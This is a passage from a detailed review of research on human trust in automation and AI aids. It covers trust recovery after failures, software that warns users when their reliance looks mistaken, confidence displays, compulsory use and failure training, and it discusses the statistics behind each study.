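These drivers could see without being told whether the car was in its lane. This feedback was mode-dependent, because they could see how the automation performed only while it was steering, but they probably left the automation on for most of the drive. They took over an average of 1.3 times in the first drive, on a sunny day, and 3.3 times in the second, when it rained heavily and the car drifted slightly. The quick recovery therefore fits Gao and Lee's explanation that trust returns sooner when people can see the automation working again.

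Average trust was 3.8 on the rainy drive, compared with 5.7 on the sunny drive, and drivers spent less of their time on the videos (27%, down from 42%). Everyone did the sunny drive first, so the order may have played a part, but the result agrees with Lee's finding that operators monitored distrusted automation more. The Dalhousie lab's explanation assumes instead that distrust makes people stop looking. Both could be true if distrust makes people watch a system that acts for them but ignore one that only gives advice. A driver can't safely ignore a car that is steering itself, whereas someone judging colours can ignore a recommendation and lose very little.

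Ebinger and colleagues found no sign that an early failure reduces trust more than a late one. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. This matches the bee experiments, where early losses made little difference to people with full feedback. With only 20 drivers per group, though, the data are compatible with an early failure reducing trust by about 12 percentage points more than a late one, or by about 19 points less. The drivers had also already spent half an hour with automation, so even the early failure wasn't really part of a first impression, although the experimenters told them that each drive used a different version.

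### Do failures count for more than successes?

Researchers have long found that people lose trust in automation faster than they gain it, so trust can stay too low even when people see every result.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured this trial by trial. Its 75 participants first studied 150 pictures. On each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two pictures, they could also tell whether the aid had been right, even if they had ignored it. The aid's reliability was fixed at 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the average change in trust after a trial, with trust measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

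| Aid's advice | Participant's first answer | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. An unbiased learner would do much the same, although people usually describe this pattern as a negativity bias. Someone who follows the delta rule moves their estimate by a fixed fraction of its distance from the outcome. If they think an aid is 75% reliable, that distance is 0.25 after a success and 0.75 after a failure, so a failure moves their estimate three times as far. Average trust at the end of the experiment was around 70. If trust ratings work roughly like probabilities, an unbiased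 learner at that level would show a ratio of a little over two, which leaves only a modest bias to explain.

The final trust ratings support the same conclusion. They were 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, so only the rating for the 70% aid was far below the aid's actual reliability.

If trust rises and falls by the amounts in the table, the gains and losses balance when the aid is right about three times in four. Rittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues that fits this, in which trust fell steadily with a 70% reliable aid but not with an 80% or 90% reliable one. The balance point would also explain some of the Dalhousie results. The aid that started at 50% reliability was below that point for three of its six blocks, while the aid that started at 70% was below it for only one, and trust dipped during that block. But trust in the first aid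 should then have risen in the last three blocks, and it kept falling. The participants also couldn't tell for certain when either aid had failed.

Two smaller differences in the table matter for the pump operator. A success raised trust more when the participant had been wrong (+1.9) than when they had been right anyway (+1.2). A skilled operator may therefore gain less trust from watching a good controller than a less skilled one would, even when both see the same runs. A failure lowered trust less when the participant's final answer was still right (−3.7) than when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one (−5.0). People partly forgive errors that do no harm, which could help over-trust persist until an error causes harm.

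### Which designs can tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that trust will be too low soon after a system improves. Their predictions differ if the experimenter controls what people see and continues the experiment for long enough. The table assumes that the system ends up perfect, as the Dalhousie aids did, so people have no new failures to consider.

| Explanation | Right answers hidden | Right answers shown | Right answers shown for much longer |
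|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Trust stays low | Trust recovers | Trust has already recovered |
| Slow updating | Trust rises little, if at all | Trust rises but lags behind | Trust catches up |
| Lasting first impression | Trust stays low | Trust stays low | Trust stays low |
| Failures weigh more | Trust stays low | Trust rises, more slowly than it fell | Trust catches up |

Rittenberg and colleagues' study and the 2024 follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations because they hid the answers from participants. Experiments that show the answers are more informative. Taken at face value, Holland and Neyedli's flat ratings fit only a lasting first impression or participants who weren't looking. The ship experiments fit slow updating better. Most students gave the latest results extra weight, so a model that weighted every past result equally described few of them well. This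 is hard to reconcile with a first impression that never fades, at least when students are asked about the aid's next answer.

To isolate the effect of missing evidence, an experiment would compare people who see the right answers with people who don't, keeping everything else the same. The Dalhousie series comes close, but its experiments recruited different kinds of people and showed the advice at different points in a trial. Random assignment within one experiment would fix this, as it did with the beans. A third group that starts to see the answers only after the aid has improved would also help. If evidence was all they lacked, their trust should start to rise then.

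Other changes to the experiments would test the remaining explanations. Keeping the aid at its new level of performance for several hundred trials would show whether trust was still rising or had stopped. Telling half of the participants that a technician had replaced the aid, while leaving it unchanged, would show how much of their distrust came from its history. To test whether failures affect trust more than successes do, experimenters would need to compare people's changes in trust with those of an unbiased learner who had the same starting estimate, because gains and losses in trust will differ in size even if people weigh failures and successes equally.

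These experiments would still not reproduce the pump operator's situation if they used an aid that gives advice on every trial. Of the studies here, only those of the pasteurisation plant and the self-steering car used automation that people could not observe once they had taken over, and in both, people chose how much of it to see. A direct test would be to repair a controller while it is switched off, then have a random half of the operators turn it back on. Experiments with trust calibration cues come closer to this test, because the cue prompts people to reconsider a choice they would otherwise have kept making.

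## Experiments with warnings shown when trust looks wrong

If mistaken trust keeps people from the evidence that would correct it, one remedy is to interrupt them with a warning. Okamura and Yamada built software that tracks which tasks a person hands to an automated system and which they do by hand. It shows a warning, which they call a trust calibration cue, only when those choices suggest over-trust or under-trust, rather than keeping a gauge on the screen all the time.

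### How the software detects a mistake

The software uses the behavioural definitions of the two errors. Over-trust means *T* > *S* and *M* > *R*, and under-trust means *T* < *S* and *M* < *R*. (As before, *T* is the user's trust, *S* their self-confidence, *R* the system's reliability and *M* the user's actual ability.) The software uses reliance as a stand-in for trust, so it treats a choice of "Auto" as *T* > *S* and a choice of "Manual" as *T* < *S*. It has to compare *M* with *R* using other data, such as the system's sensor readings and the user's results in practice runs.

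People also choose whether to use an automated system for reasons other than accuracy. In their first experiment, which had a time limit, Okamura and Yamada expected an inspection to take 10 seconds with the automatic system and 15 by hand. Someone who knew the system was less accurate might still use it to finish sooner. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *M* by a factor below 1 for people who would rather not do the task themselves. With a factor of 0.7, a user who gets 80% right by hand would count as over-trusting only if the system's reliability fell below 56%. Their experiments didn't include this factor, so some of the over-trust they detected may have been a preference for speed.

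A single odd choice could be a slip or a deliberate test, so the software checks three choices in a row. It flags each choice that satisfies both inequalities and shows a cue if it has flagged the current choice and at least one of the previous two. For example, a person who uses a failing system on the first and third of three tasks gets a cue, but using it only on every third task never triggers one.

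### Inspecting roads in a storm

In the first experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road with a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone check for potholes or check a picture of the road themselves. Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online and analysed data from 116. The other 78 had steered the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time.

The experimenters told participants that people inspecting by hand were correct about 75% of the time on average, and that the drone's reliability was very high but could vary with the weather. The weather was good for six checkpoints, and the drone was 90% reliable. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. Participants who inspected by hand during the storm were correct about 86% of the time, so switching to manual was the better choice.

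One group got no cues. The others each got a different kind: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came immediately after the participant pressed "Auto". The table compares the good weather with the part of the storm when cues could affect behaviour.

| Cue | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Sensitivity, storm | Accuracy, storm |
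|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Triangle | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Written message | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Without cues, the increase in manual choices was not significant (*p* = 0.28). It was significant in all four groups with cues, but that doesn't show that all four cues worked. When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups directly during the storm, only the written message led to significantly more manual choices than no cue. They think it worked best because it mentioned the choice, which was something the user could act on. The tone may have been hard to hear over the thunder.

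Sensitivity, or *d*′, measures how well someone distinguishes roads with potholes from roads without them. It is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An inspector who reports 80% of potholes, and wrongly reports one on 20% of clear roads, has a *d*′ of about 1.7. Random guessing gives a *d*′ of zero, and so does reporting "no pothole" every time, even though that answer would be right at two thirds of the checkpoints. The group with the written message had significantly higher sensitivity in the storm than the uncued group.

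Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups (*p* = 0.18), but the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of the cue. Someone who does 63% of inspections by hand at 86% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time, should get about 73% right. Someone who does only 22% by hand, as the uncued group did, should get about 58% right. The actual results were close, at 72% and 60%. With only six inspections per person, a difference of this size is hard to distinguish from chance.

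### Testing both errors

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) repeated the task with 70 new participants, using only the written message. This time the weather changed twice, and the software could also warn people who inspected by hand when the drone was better. The drone was 88% reliable in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate test, 32 people who did everything by hand averaged 83% in good weather and 79% in a storm.

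The table shows the share of manual choices in each period of eight checkpoints.

| Order of weather | Cue | People | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 18 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 14 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

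At the first change of weather, both cued groups changed their behaviour significantly and neither uncued group did. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cue corrected both over-trust and under-trust, but they analysed each group separately and didn't test whether cued and uncued participants differed.

The evidence that cues help is reasonably good for over-trust but weak for under-trust. When a storm followed good weather, cued participants did half of their inspections by hand, compared with 28% for the uncued group, a difference about twice its standard error. When good weather followed a storm, the share of manual choices fell in both groups, as it should have, to 22% with the cue and 32% without it. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 11 percentage points.

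People also had less to gain from correcting under-trust than over-trust. An average person got 5 fewer inspections right out of every 100 when choosing manual in good weather, and 29 fewer when relying on the drone in a storm.

The cue made no visible difference to people who began in a storm, with 45% of choices manual with it and 46% without. The cue may help most when people have just got used to a system that works. In the second storm, the group without the cue went from 32% to 63% manual choices, a significant change (*p* = 0.02). Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 inspections had taught this group enough about the drone and the weather. In this task, people could correct their over-trust on their own within minutes, at least if they had been through a storm before.

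A third experiment, in Okamura's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, replaced separate inspections with continuous flying. Participants had to keep a drone on a winding course and could take over from the autopilot at any moment. The software checked who was steering every 0.12 seconds and counted participants as relying on the autopilot if it had been in control for more than half of a 12-second period. The autopilot was better than the average person in good weather and worse in a storm.

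Of the 32 people in the analysis, the 17 without cues flew manually for 67% of the first good-weather stretch, 69% of the storm and 57% of the final good-weather stretch. For the 15 with cues, the figures were 51%, 74% and 48%. The problem in this experiment was mainly under-trust. In a questionnaire, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Seeing the drone drift seems to have influenced people more than an indicator that rated the autopilot highly.

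Without cues, participants' interventions increased the average distance from the centre of the course to 3.51 metres, from 2.72 metres for the autopilot alone. With cues, the average was 2.39 metres. The difference between cued and uncued participants fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), so the result is encouraging but not firm evidence that cues can reduce harmful under-trust.

### Obeying a warning and revising an estimate

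Okamura and Yamada attribute their results to a dilemma in which people can't get new evidence until they change their behaviour. But in the pothole task, participants who got no cue and kept relying on the drone already had ample evidence. They had a reliability indicator and a loud, dark storm to go by, and whenever they used the drone, its verdict appeared for three seconds with a picture of the road.

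Okamura and Yamada did not show participants the correct answers, because a real inspection system wouldn't have them either. That may matter a good deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people saw the correct answers, they adjusted how much they relied on AI language models to the quality of the models' advice. They relied on the advice heavily from the start, 83% of the time in one experiment, and the paper suggests that without timely feedback people may keep relying on models that are consistently wrong.

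To act on the indicator, participants also had to compare the drone's reliability with their own, whereas the written cue gave them the result of that comparison.

Participants may simply have obeyed the cue. Okamura deliberately worded it indirectly in the flying task, to make people reconsider instead of following it blindly. But participants had only two options, so telling them that their choice might not be a good idea amounted to recommending the other one. They could switch without forming any view of the drone. The experiments recorded what people chose, not how reliable they thought the drone was, so they can't show whether anyone's trust changed.

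Biswas and colleagues point out that people may revise their stated belief about an AI system without changing how much they rely on it. In the drone experiments, people may instead have changed how much they relied on the system without changing what they believed about it.

The frequency of the cues hints that one or two were not enough to permanently correct most people's estimates. In the first experiment, the written message appeared for 48% of participants at the ninth checkpoint, 28% at the eleventh, 38% at the fourteenth and 7% at the fifteenth. In the flying task, cues appeared 38% of the time in the first stretch of good weather and still 30% of the time in the last. With a lasting correction, these rates should have fallen quickly and stayed low. Some participants may also have ignored the cues throughout.

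Cues could still correct under-trust if operators obeyed them without believing them. Suppose the pump operator obeys each cue by using the repaired controller for one run, then returns to manual. The software flags the return, finds another flag two runs earlier and shows the cue again, so the operator uses the controller every other run. An operator who has ten earlier runs in mind would need to see 11 good controller runs in a row before preferring the controller again, which would take about 22 runs at this rate. By then the operator would prefer the controller because of its results.

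Obeying the warnings does less to correct over-trust than under-trust. As with compulsory manual shifts, over-trusting operators may go back to using the controller once the warnings stop and trust it as much as before.

### What the software has to know

To warn the right people, the software needs good estimates of *M* and *R*. These were easy to get in the drone experiments, because the experimenters controlled the weather and the drone's reliability and had measured or could assume how well people did by hand. A system in use has to estimate both, and its estimate of its own reliability may be wrong in the same situations where a warning is needed.

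Suppose the pump controller has a faulty sensor that it can't detect. The controller gets 60% of runs right, but the software estimates 95%. The operator gets 80% right and has sensibly switched the controller off. The software would classify this as under-trust and prompt the operator to turn the controller back on. It would give no warning to a second operator who had left the controller running.

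*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a prototype chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The chatbot's estimate of itself started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. The software therefore classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had read any replies, although nobody knew whether that score reflected how reliable the chatbot was on subjects such as labour law.

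The same software updated its estimate of its own reliability before the user saw a reply, and its estimate of the user's trust afterwards. When the experimenters secretly introduced a flaw, the software could therefore classify a user as over-trusting before that user had a chance to notice the flaw.

Estimating the user's ability is no easier. Okamura and Yamada used a group average. A participant who could get 92% right by hand in good weather would have been correct to reject a drone that got 88%, but the software would still have warned them. If someone always relies on the system, there are no recent manual results to base an estimate on.

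Okamura argues that the software should advise the user and leave the decision to them, even though software with values for both *M* and *R* could assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it. The reason is that the user has to take final responsibility for the outcome. This restricts the method to jobs that a person and a machine can both do, such as security inspections or driving a car that can also drive itself.

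The user then has to decide whether to trust the warnings, and may lose faith in them after a few bad ones. Okamura says users don't face this decision because they are unaware of the software behind the warnings, but they do see its messages. A user who ignores a correct under-trust warning never finds out that it was correct, so distrust of the warnings could persist in the same way as distrust of the system.

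### Choosing when a cue is worth giving

The three-choice rule reacts only after somebody has made repeated mistakes. It also ignores what the person has seen of the system, such as which kinds of task it failed on. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, designed a method that tries to act earlier. Their Predictive Reliance Calibrator decides before each task whether a cue would do any good:

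1. A neural network, trained on other people's choices, looks at the person's history with the AI system. It predicts the probability that they will give the system the next task, once assuming they see a cue and once assuming they don't.
2. The calibrator measures how far each prediction is from the system's probability of getting the task right.
3. It shows the cue if doing so should reduce that distance by at least a set amount. A larger amount means fewer cues.

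In one case from the experiment, the system had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would use the system after a cue and a 34.9% chance without one. The cue would reduce the gap between the system's chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the calibrator showed it. The person used the system, which got the task right.

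The task was to read distorted characters in 60 images. People could type the characters themselves or leave an image to an AI system, which read about 90% of images of one type, 60% of another and none of the remaining two types. The cue was the system's confidence in its answer, which is information about the task rather than a warning that the person had chosen badly.

Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on data from 151 people who had received cues at random on anywhere from none to all of the images. It predicted up to 82% of choices correctly. They then had 52 new people do the task with the calibrator. They measured the outcome with an F-score, which is high when people give the system most of the images it can read and few of the others.

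As cues became rarer, the score fell with random cues but stayed about the same with the calibrator, and the difference between these trends was significant (*p* = 0.007). This is better evidence that timing matters than the drone experiments provide, because they had no group that received cues at random times. However, the comparison wasn't fully randomised, since the people with random cues had supplied the training data earlier.

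The calibrator's target is also questionable. It is designed to match the probability that a person uses the system to the probability that the system succeeds. If the system succeeds 70% of the time and the person 84%, the person should never use the system, but the calibrator's target would be for them to use it 70% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores the user's ability. This probably did little harm in their task, because the system's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%.

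They also describe a more worrying failure. One person gave the system the first three images, saw it get all three wrong, and typed the next two answers themselves. The system would have read the second of these correctly, but the calibrator gave no cue because the network had predicted a probability of about 96% that the person would use the system with or without one. The person had apparently lost trust after the early failures, and the network did not predict this. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that it gave too much weight to the type of image, which most people rightly left to the system, and too little to this person's experience.

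### Help that depends on reported trust

A system can ask people how much they trust it instead of guessing. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), *Adjust for Trust*, participants answered 30 questions with help from an AI assistant. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of symptoms.

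Doctors' reliance on the assistant varied with their trust, even though everyone saw the correct answers. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant give reasons for its answer if a person's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8. In a version with a real language model and science questions, people with low trust rejected 44% of correct answers instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of wrong answers instead of 56%. The share of correct final decisions at these moments of low or high trust rose from 58% to 68%.

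These figures compare only moments when trust was already low or high. The explanations may have affected who reached those levels and when, so the moments in the two groups may not be fully alike. But in the experiments with a simulated assistant, adaptive explanations also improved accuracy across all questions on which the person and the assistant initially disagreed.

Always giving explanations was less useful, and sometimes harmful. People who always saw supporting reasons also saw them for many wrong answers, and Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that this made the reasons less convincing when they were needed.

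In another version, people with high trust had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the assistant's answer. This reduced over-reliance, although the wait gave them no new information. It seems they already had enough evidence to reject some bad answers but needed time, or a nudge, to use it. For people with low trust, the assistant displayed a message for 10 seconds saying it was thinking, then gave its answer. This had little effect, although giving these people reasons had helped. The delay came before the answer, however, so they had no extra time to consider it.

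Asking people to rate their trust after every decision would be tiresome in ordinary work, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the assistant's recent accuracy, its confidence and similar data. None of their five methods produced estimates that correlated with reported trust above about 0.51, and none detected moments of high or low trust with an F-score above 0.5. With an F-score of 0.5, half of the alarms might be false and half of the real cases might be missed, so a system that relied on these estimates would give many people the wrong kind of help.

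Standard warnings may do very little. When the chatbot in Ding and colleagues' study judged that users trusted it too much, it told them to verify its output because it could make mistakes. When this warning appeared alone, the chatbot's estimate of the user's trust didn't change on 21 of 26 occasions. When it judged that users trusted it too little, it told them that it performed well in general, and its estimate stayed the same on 26 of 38 occasions. When trust seemed about right, it showed no warning, and the estimate stayed the same on 19 of 29 occasions. These results show no sign that the warnings had an effect, though a study of 15 people with no control group can't rule one out.

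Correcting or explaining a reply affected people more. When the chatbot did this in addition to any warning, the trust estimate changed on 19 of 21 occasions, though it rose on 14 of them. For people classed as over-trusting, corrections narrowed the gap between the two estimates all six times. The trust estimate rose in three of those cases, but the gap still narrowed because every correction raised the chatbot's estimate of itself.

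None of these experiments withdrew the help at the end to test whether people had learned to manage without it. The drone task could test this by giving cues in the first storm and none in the second. People who had learned what the indicator meant would switch to manual without a cue, while those who had only followed the cues probably would not. A comparison group would have to go through both storms without cues, because the uncued participants in Okamura and Yamada's second experiment also improved between storms, from 46% manual choices to 63%.

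## Tests of other ways to supply the missing evidence

A warning prompts users to think again but gives them little evidence of how well the system works. Researchers have tried to supply that evidence by showing people how a system performs even when they don't rely on it, making them use it or work without it, or bringing its errors into view. Trust repair aims instead to win back trust after a failure, with or without evidence that the system deserves it.

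Researchers have mostly tested these methods as ways to prevent mistaken trust. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers, published from 1992 to 2023, on matching people's trust to what a system can do. They group the methods by whether help comes before, during or after use, and don't count how many studies began with people whose trust was already mistaken. Their discussion suggests roughly ten. They give two examples of help that adapts to a user's current trust: Okamura and Yamada's cues, and a robot that inferred its human partner's trust from their behaviour. They cite eight more papers on repairing trust after a malfunction. The true number is probably higher, because some of the other studies changed a system's reliability partway through and measured whether trust changed with it. None of the 96 papers was a field study.

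### Observing without relying

Someone who rejects an aid's advice can still learn from it if they see the advice and later find out the right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested how much finding out the right answer matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI language model, one at a time, and answered each again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how persuasive the model had become.

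When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no more willing to follow the good model than the bad one. They would also have learned almost nothing by comparing the model's answers with their own, because students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

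One of the four experiments varied both the model's record and the feedback, and the pattern was the same. This is close to the comparison that the Dalhousie experiments lacked, although the model's accuracy didn't change gradually. Holland and Neyedli's feedback had left trust flat. Perhaps people learned more here because it is much easier to tell a model that is always wrong from one that is always right than to notice an aid's accuracy changing by ten points at a time.

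Feedback mainly corrected over-trust, because people already relied heavily on the model and good advice did little to increase that. Feedback could also mislead people, since a short record is weak evidence if the next case may be different. In the fifth conversation, the model's arguments sometimes supported a wrong answer, whatever its record. The 24 participants who saw a false claim from a model that had been right four times moved their confidence towards the claim by an average of 46 points.

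If someone has stopped using an aid, the equivalent would be to display its unused recommendations alongside the results. This mainly remedies under-trust, and it works only if someone can establish the right answer soon enough for the comparison to be useful. Otherwise, the system can at least display an estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be correct.

The best-known test of a display showing an aid's confidence is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like a real aircraft, using an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first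 response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

A display of an aid's confidence in each case can be more useful than a single figure for its overall accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aid is right 80% of the time and its user 70% of the time. A user who knows only these figures should always follow the aid, and will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in 70% of cases and is right in 95% of them, but is right in only 45% of the rest. A user who follows the aid when its confidence is high, and otherwise decides alone, will be right about 88% of the time. The display corrects over-trust in the difficult cases and under-trust in the easy ones.

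If the confidence reports are meaningless, however, the same strategy is worse than ignoring them. The aid is then right 80% of the time whatever confidence it reports, and a user who overrules it in 30% of cases will be right only 77% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which unreliable uncertainty cues led to over-trust. In another, people given false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded the information because they could see how the system performed. A confidence display is therefore safest where users also see results, as McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did when a response to the ice failed. Reading the display also takes attention, and some experiments in the survey found that uncertainty displays increased workload.

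More recent experiments with AI advice have compared confidence displays with other kinds of information. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Questions from the AI produced a significant improvement, while explanations in words made little difference. Participants liked a display that let them compare performance, but it didn't necessarily improve their choices.

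People can score higher on tests of reliance without getting better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people accepted correct advice or overruled wrong advice from an AI that combined several types of data. They did so in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the AI's overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a separate recommendation based on each type of data. The increase came from accepting the AI's advice more often, with no detectable improvement in spotting its errors. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 75%. This extra detail may help people who under-trust a good system, but it would probably do harm if the system were usually wrong.

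Information about a system's past performance can have side effects too. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically. Participants could open an image to check an identification before accepting it. All four drones were always right for half of the participants, while one drone was right only 70% of the time for the others.

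Participants who got no information about the drones' performance, and had only their own experience to go on, checked the faulty drone about as often as the perfect ones and trusted it no less. When participants did get this information, those with four perfect drones checked them much less and trusted them more. Those with one faulty drone checked it more than their other three, and answered more accurately than people who had to find the fault themselves. But they also checked the three perfect drones more, and trusted them less, than people whose drones were all perfect, so correcting over-trust in one drone had created some under-trust in the others. Participants who got both performance information and training with example scenarios came closest to checking only where it was useful.

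### Making people use the system, or work without it

A display can't show everything about an idle pump controller, but a supervisor can order the operator to turn it on. There is less direct evidence about compulsory use than about displays. The operators in Gao and Lee's data had to start every trial in automatic mode, but there was no comparison group that could avoid it, so the data can't show how much the compulsion helped.

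The required length of a compulsory trial depends on how much the operator already knows. The pump operator remembers ten of the controller's runs, six of them good, and gets 80% of runs right by hand. Suppose the operator weighs old and new runs equally and goes back to the controller only if it looks better than manual control at the end of the trial.

| Compulsory runs | Good runs needed | Chance that a repaired controller (95% reliable) manages this | Good runs lost on average if the fault remains |
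|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10 | 0% | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 74% | 4 |
| 30 | 27 | 94% | 6 |

A ten-run trial can't persuade this operator, even if every run is good. It might even do harm, because the manager would think the operator had given the controller a fair chance and still preferred manual control. A trial of 30 runs would usually succeed, but would lose six good runs if nobody had repaired the fault. That may be too many if a bad run ruins a batch of milk.

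Low-stakes practice is a less risky way to supply the evidence. The operator could run the controller on water at the end of a shift, when a mistake does no damage. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which a training phase helped people calibrate their trust in an automated teammate. But practice can mislead if it is easier than the real work. Suppose the controller gets 95% of runs right with water and only 70% with cream. After 30 good practice runs, the operator will go from under-trusting the controller to over-trusting it. They will trust it more than their own work and use it for cream, which they would have handled better by hand.

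Practice is also a poor remedy for people who already trust a system too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency in experts or beginners. This is to be expected if the system works well throughout the practice, since people then have no failures to learn from.

Over-trusting users may learn more from working without the system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows what can happen to people's skills while they rely on an aid. In the experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which developed faults such as leaking valves. One group always worked by hand. The others worked by hand, then with an aid for three blocks of trials, then by hand again. All the aids diagnosed faults, and the most highly automated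 one also carried out the steps needed to deal with them.

People who had used an aid later diagnosed faults by hand as well as people who had never had one. But people who had used the most automated aid didn't get better at keeping the capsule stable by hand, while the other groups did. Manzey and colleagues warn that a session of a few hours may understate how much skill people lose over months or years.

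Scheduled manual periods could keep such skills in use, but a rare manual shift may give operators the wrong idea of their ability. Bainbridge (1983) points out that an operator who takes over a process may set it oscillating and then struggle to tell whether the process or their own adjustments are at fault. Suppose a rusty operator gets 65% of runs right, the controller gets 75%, and the operator could get 80% with regular practice. A single manual shift will make the controller look better and, if anything, strengthen the operator's reliance on it, although regular manual shifts would have shown that the operator could do better. During those regular shifts, however, operators would lose the automation's help, and accidents may happen while they relearn the job.

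A milder version is to have people attempt each task before they see the system's answer. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), experiments have found that this kind of requirement reduces over-reliance on AI advice but takes more effort. Attempting each task first also gives people a continuous record of their own ability. The same paper cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort, so making checks quicker might reduce over-trust without requiring people to do the whole task themselves.

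### Training with failures

If over-trust persists because people rarely see an aid make errors, trainers can show them some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with the space capsule, using an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed its cause. They warned all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure they knew. For the others, it worked perfectly until the test. They analyzed data from 23 engineering students.

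In the test, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% didn't notice the tenth fault before the capsule reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students with that experience had also checked the capsule's readings more often while no alarm was showing, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. A general warning evidently didn't replace the experience of a failure.

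By the next missed alarm, three faults later, the two groups were about equal, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The first group seems to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Failure training is valuable because people learn this before they face a real emergency.

The lesson was narrow, though. At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants accepted it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch for missed alarms. Trainers would therefore have to demonstrate each important way a system can fail.

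In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined how long the effect of one failure lasts. They gave 88 students the most highly automated aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted this final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
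|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

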